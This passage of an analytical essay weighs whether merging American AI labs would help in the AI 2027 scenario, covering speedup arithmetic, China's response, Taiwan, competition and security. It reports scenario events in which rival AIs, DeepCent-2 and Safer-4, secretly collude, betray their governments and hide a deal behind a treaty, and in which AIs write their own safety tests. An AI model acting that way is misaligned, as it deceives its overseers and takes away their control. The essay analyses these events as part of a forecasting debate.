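The story only partly supports the claim about safety, because OpenBrain slows down before the merger. Still, a president who expects a merger to be possible might accept a slowdown more readily. The enlarged project also attracts hundreds of alignment researchers by January, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think their different schools of thought reduce groupthink.

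Once OpenBrain is ahead again, though, it doesn't stop. When superintelligence arrives in April 2028, AIs have written most of the tests meant to show it is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. In the race ending, the United States has a larger lead of three months without any merger, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" AI 2027 is fictional, but it seems to reflect doubt that a lead would make a company much more cautious.

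In their 2024 Forethought research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the best argument that pooling compute could reduce racing. A country that is far ahead has less reason to race. If pooling compute speeds up American development early on, the United States has more room to slow down later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work is especially valuable. But they also point out that a government that merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down then, even with a larger lead.

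How long the merged project could pause depends on how much the merger speeds up research. Suppose the two countries start level, as they do in December 2027 in the story, and the merged project works 1.6 times as fast as DeepCent. After five months it has done eight months of research at DeepCent's pace, so it could stop for three months before DeepCent caught up. If the merger makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the possible pause after five months is six weeks. OpenBrain's first slowdown set it back a few months, so a merger might allow one more like it, provided China does nothing in response.

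### China's reaction and mutual sabotage

In AI 2027, China's AIs are about as good as OpenBrain's by December, but China increasingly fears that the United States will use its new chips to build an insurmountable lead. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if they don't.

Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither government wants to look weak or trusts the technical methods for checking the other's compliance, so they agree on nothing. The United States then tightens its export controls and requires location tracking on all chips.

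The merger makes this crisis worse by widening the gap in compute quickly. But without the merger, the United States might have been the country considering an attack, since the White House had already asked for a plan to strike Chinese datacenters. The merger may change which government is tempted to use force more than it changes the total risk.

Taiwan is the obvious target for China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in the story, and Chinese hawks were already calling for action against Taiwan. A blockade would leave OpenBrain's existing chips running, so the damage would build slowly. The scenario's compute forecast has the world's supply growing 2.25-fold a year. If the merged project's compute would otherwise grow at that rate, losing 80% of new chips would leave it with 23% less compute after five months and 44% less after a year. A blockade that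 began in December would hardly delay superintelligence expected in April. If the takeoff lasted another year, the blockade would cancel more than half of a 2.5-fold gain in compute.

Sabotage works faster. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent partly because it has to test each dataset many times in case the Americans have planted data to corrupt its AI's training. By February the Americans' most promising targets are outside the well-defended development zone: its supply of new chips, its electricity and the few people who still work there.

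Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain too, though Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the effect is smaller and give no figure. If China could slow the merged project by 40%, as much as American attacks slow DeepCent by February, a 1.6-fold speedup would become 0.96-fold, leaving OpenBrain slightly slower than with no merger and no sabotage. But only the additional attacks that the merger provokes count against it, because the two countries have been attacking each other since the theft of Agent-2, nine months earlier.

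In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI tells the president that he can do nothing, race or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to nuclear war, and China is already making vague threats. The president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose." He hopes that China will not fight, or that the two countries can make a deal before a war goes nuclear. Nothing in the story suggests that the American advantage in compute makes this gamble safe.

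The gamble succeeds because China's AI, DeepCent-2, is disloyal. In July, it secretly offers to betray its country. It and the American AI, Safer-4, agree to divide the resources of space between them and hide their deal behind a peace treaty that both governments welcome. To enforce the treaty, they design a new AI together, along with chips that can run nothing else, and both countries begin replacing their old chips with these.

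In a long response to AI 2027, Gatlen doubts that rival AIs could make such deals. Gatlen's objections concern the similar bargain in the race ending, where the weaker AI would struggle to check that the stronger one wasn't deceiving it while they designed a successor. Combining the two AIs' values would also be hard, and the work might take long enough for people to become suspicious. The July deal is somewhat easier, since the new AI mainly has to enforce a treaty, but DeepCent-2 would still have to trust a design it might not fully understand. Gatlen also argues that a less capable AI could do great harm, for example by getting China to threaten American labs or bomb their datacenters. If so, a large lead would not make OpenBrain safe from attack.

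### A Chinese merger in response

In AI 2027, China has already combined its AI companies when the American merger takes place, so it cannot respond with a merger of its own. In reality, China's leading developers remain separate, so it still could. Forethought warns that centralizing American development might prompt China to centralize too, and that China might do so faster and more efficiently. Hadshar and Davidson's tentative best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify.

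If both countries merged their labs and gained the same speedup, the American lead would shrink. A rival six months behind would need less than four months to reach the leader's current position if it started working 1.6 times as fast. Both countries would also reach superintelligence sooner, with less time to pause on the way.

A Chinese merger would start from a small base, since all of China had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But a country that trails in hardware could benefit from sharing algorithms and trained models, which takes much less time than making chips.

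One online critic argues that AI 2027 gives China too little reason to merge its AI labs. In this critic's view, the gap in algorithms between China and the United States is small, and the difference between a well-run lab and a badly run one can be several times larger. Government officials would hardly notice the gap, and reorganizing the labs might harm how they are run, which matters more. The critic also thinks the scenario neglects Chinese companies' reasons for publishing their models. Free models reduce the profits that Western companies can expect, which discourages investment in those companies. If AI is most useful in combination with factories, spreading it everywhere also favors the country with the most industry.

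In reply, one defender of the scenario suggested a "light-touch" nationalization, in which companies use one another's models and secrets but avoid the problems of a full takeover. Another said that Chinese leaders might order a merger if they only thought that AI was very important, that they were behind and that nationalization would help, but agreed that it might not speed up progress. An American merger would give them a much clearer motive than they have in the scenario.

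### Whether one company would lead

AI 2027 has one leading American company, but several critics think there would be more than one. Scott Alexander defended this choice by arguing that most industries have a single leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that a fast takeoff would turn a small lead in time into a large gap in ability. Gatlen finds the story inconsistent and asks why the same logic does not leave DeepCent far behind, even though companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind drop out of the race.

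Alexander is right about the size of the gap. At a progress multiplier of 25, two months of work produces more than four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. But a follower whose AI later becomes equally helpful can make the same progress in two months, so the lead, measured in time, need not grow.

In the story, DeepCent also has advantages over OpenBrain's American rivals, which have to catch up through their own research. It has stolen Agent-2, and it has a spy inside OpenBrain until August 2027. This answers much of Gatlen's objection, but it makes the result depend on a successful theft.

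Gatlen gives three reasons to expect several strong American developers even in a fast takeoff. Other labs can learn from OpenBrain's products, papers and former employees. Elite researchers are scarce, so no company can simply hire far more of them. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also have enough political influence, even without lawsuits, to stop the government from favoring one company or combining them all.

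The scarcity of researchers matters less once AIs do all the research, as they do by the time of the merger. The flow of ideas between labs is harder to dismiss. The critical essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* points out that nondisclosure agreements have limited effect, that people from different labs talk at parties, and that OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. In a reply, a commenter who is apparently one of the scenario's authors accepts that the race is closer than it had seemed, but still considers a single leader a reasonable guess because chance alone could give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

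A couple of months is much less than the six-month gap in the story, and a closer race would make the merger harder to justify.

AI Futures Project gave a more general defense in reply to a reader who expected many competing models to evolve side by side. It cited "pretty strong returns to scale in AI" and predicted that competition would become more winner-take-all as the intelligence explosion begins, with small developers struggling against giant datacenters and training runs. Its wargames usually include one leader and a handful of companies close behind.

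This is a good argument against hundreds of small competitors, but it has little bearing on whether five large ones would become one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have giant datacenters. If doubling the inputs to research less than doubles its speed, as in most estimates, a company with half the leader's compute can also do research at more than half the leader's speed.

Another critic, a blogger, complains that AI 2027 practically erases OpenAI's American competitors and reads it as an unintended investor pitch for OpenAI. The blogger finds the merger especially absurd because the government in effect liquidates a company's competitors and forces them to sell their hardware to that company. A commenter who defended the scenario replied that the rivals still exist but have less influence because their AIs are weaker. The commenter also suggested that the labs could merge as partners and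 check one another's work. This would be easier for the rivals to accept and would give the merged project several sources of expertise.

The two also disagreed about how much compute matters. The blogger argued that if compute were always the main factor, China's DeepSeek would not be so prominent and Meta's Llama 4 would have been a great success. The commenter answered that human researchers devised DeepSeek's better design, whereas in AI 2027 the AIs invent and test the designs, so more chips mean more researchers and more experiments. The blogger accepted this logic but thought it relied on heavy assumptions. The disagreement is partly about timing. Human skill can outweigh a large difference in compute today, so a merger now would be a riskier bet than one after AI has taken over the research.

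### The cost of reorganizing and losing competitors

A merged project with much more compute would still need to be well run. Forethought expects a centralized project to be more bureaucratic and thinks that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. Hadshar and Davidson do not estimate either effect and are unsure whether the additional compute would outweigh them.

It is easier to calculate how large the losses would have to be to offset the gain. The table uses three of the speedups estimated earlier for a 2.5-fold gain in compute. The lowest applies if the leader already learns half of what its rivals discover, and the highest applies if no work is duplicated. The last column shows the case where all research stops for a month during the reorganization.

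| Speedup from extra compute | Loss of efficiency that cancels it | Time to break even after a one-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 6 months |
| 1.6 | 38% | 2.7 months |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.7 months |

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives five months after the merger. With a speedup of 1.2, a project that lost the first of those months would still end the period behind where it would have been without merging. OpenBrain's own chips can keep running, so a complete stop is unlikely, but new security checks, new managers and arguments over whose methods to use could easily cost several weeks of progress. AIs might do much of this work faster than people could, but they would not settle a dispute among the chief executives on the Oversight Committee.

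The loss of variety is harder to measure. One participant in the online discussion asked how much of a lab's progress comes from outside it, and guessed that a lab might have about 500 researchers while 10,000 or even 100,000 people elsewhere do work that could advance AI. If progress depends on many people trying odd ideas until one succeeds, an AI that can replace a lab's staff still cannot replace this wider search. Others replied that most contributors work at about ten organizations, which have good AIs and much of the world's compute.

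That reply makes a merger look worse, because the merger would put five or six of those ten organizations under one management. The merged project could keep separate teams pursuing different ideas with their own chips. This would preserve some of the variety, but also some of the duplication the merger was supposed to remove. Competition also exposes bad decisions, since a lab that backs the wrong method sees its rivals pull ahead. A single project would have to judge its own methods, with only China for comparison.

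Losing competitors could also make the project more willing to slow down. When several labs race, each has a reason to neglect safety to avoid being overtaken, and a merger removes that pressure among domestic labs. Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest. Teams inside one project can still race one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies. A merger would also remove the reasons competing labs have to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

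Concentrated power affects the pace in a similar way. If no other Western lab had comparable skill, fewer people could recognize that the project was taking a dangerous shortcut and say so publicly. AI 2027 partly avoids this by giving committee seats to the rival executives, who are more skeptical of OpenBrain's safety record. But they also gain a stake in the project's success, and by April 2028 they have let it continue. AI 2040, a later plan by the same authors, tries to keep many companies at the frontier instead.

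### One target instead of several

A merger gives foreign spies fewer security systems to break into, and the government could give one project its best protection. But Forethought expects that a merged project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. It might also be large enough to have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs would have had. Governments could get some of the security benefit without a merger by requiring strong security at every lab.

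Hadshar and Davidson think the added protection would do more to keep AI models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. One successful theft could cancel much of the merger's effect on the lead. If the merged project were three months ahead and China stole its latest model, China would gain those three months of progress at once. China would still have fewer chips, so the United States could pull ahead again, but it would have to rebuild its lead from zero.

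Separate labs also back each other up. In 2025 the leading American developers were no more than about two months apart, so if sabotage had ruined the leader's models, another company could have taken its place with little delay. A merger removes that backup. In AI 2027 the backup is already less useful, because the other American companies are further behind the leader than DeepCent is.

China's experience in the story shows a drawback of depending on a single project. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that centralization gives DeepCent better security sooner but also creates a single point of failure, so DeepCent works more cautiously and adds internal checks and failsafes. These precautions are partly why cyberwarfare slows DeepCent more than OpenBrain. The merged OpenBrain would be harder to destroy physically, since its chips would be spread over dozens of sites, but those sites would run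 the same models and much of the same code. A hidden flaw in either could affect every site, and to guard against that, OpenBrain would need many of the checks that slow DeepCent down.
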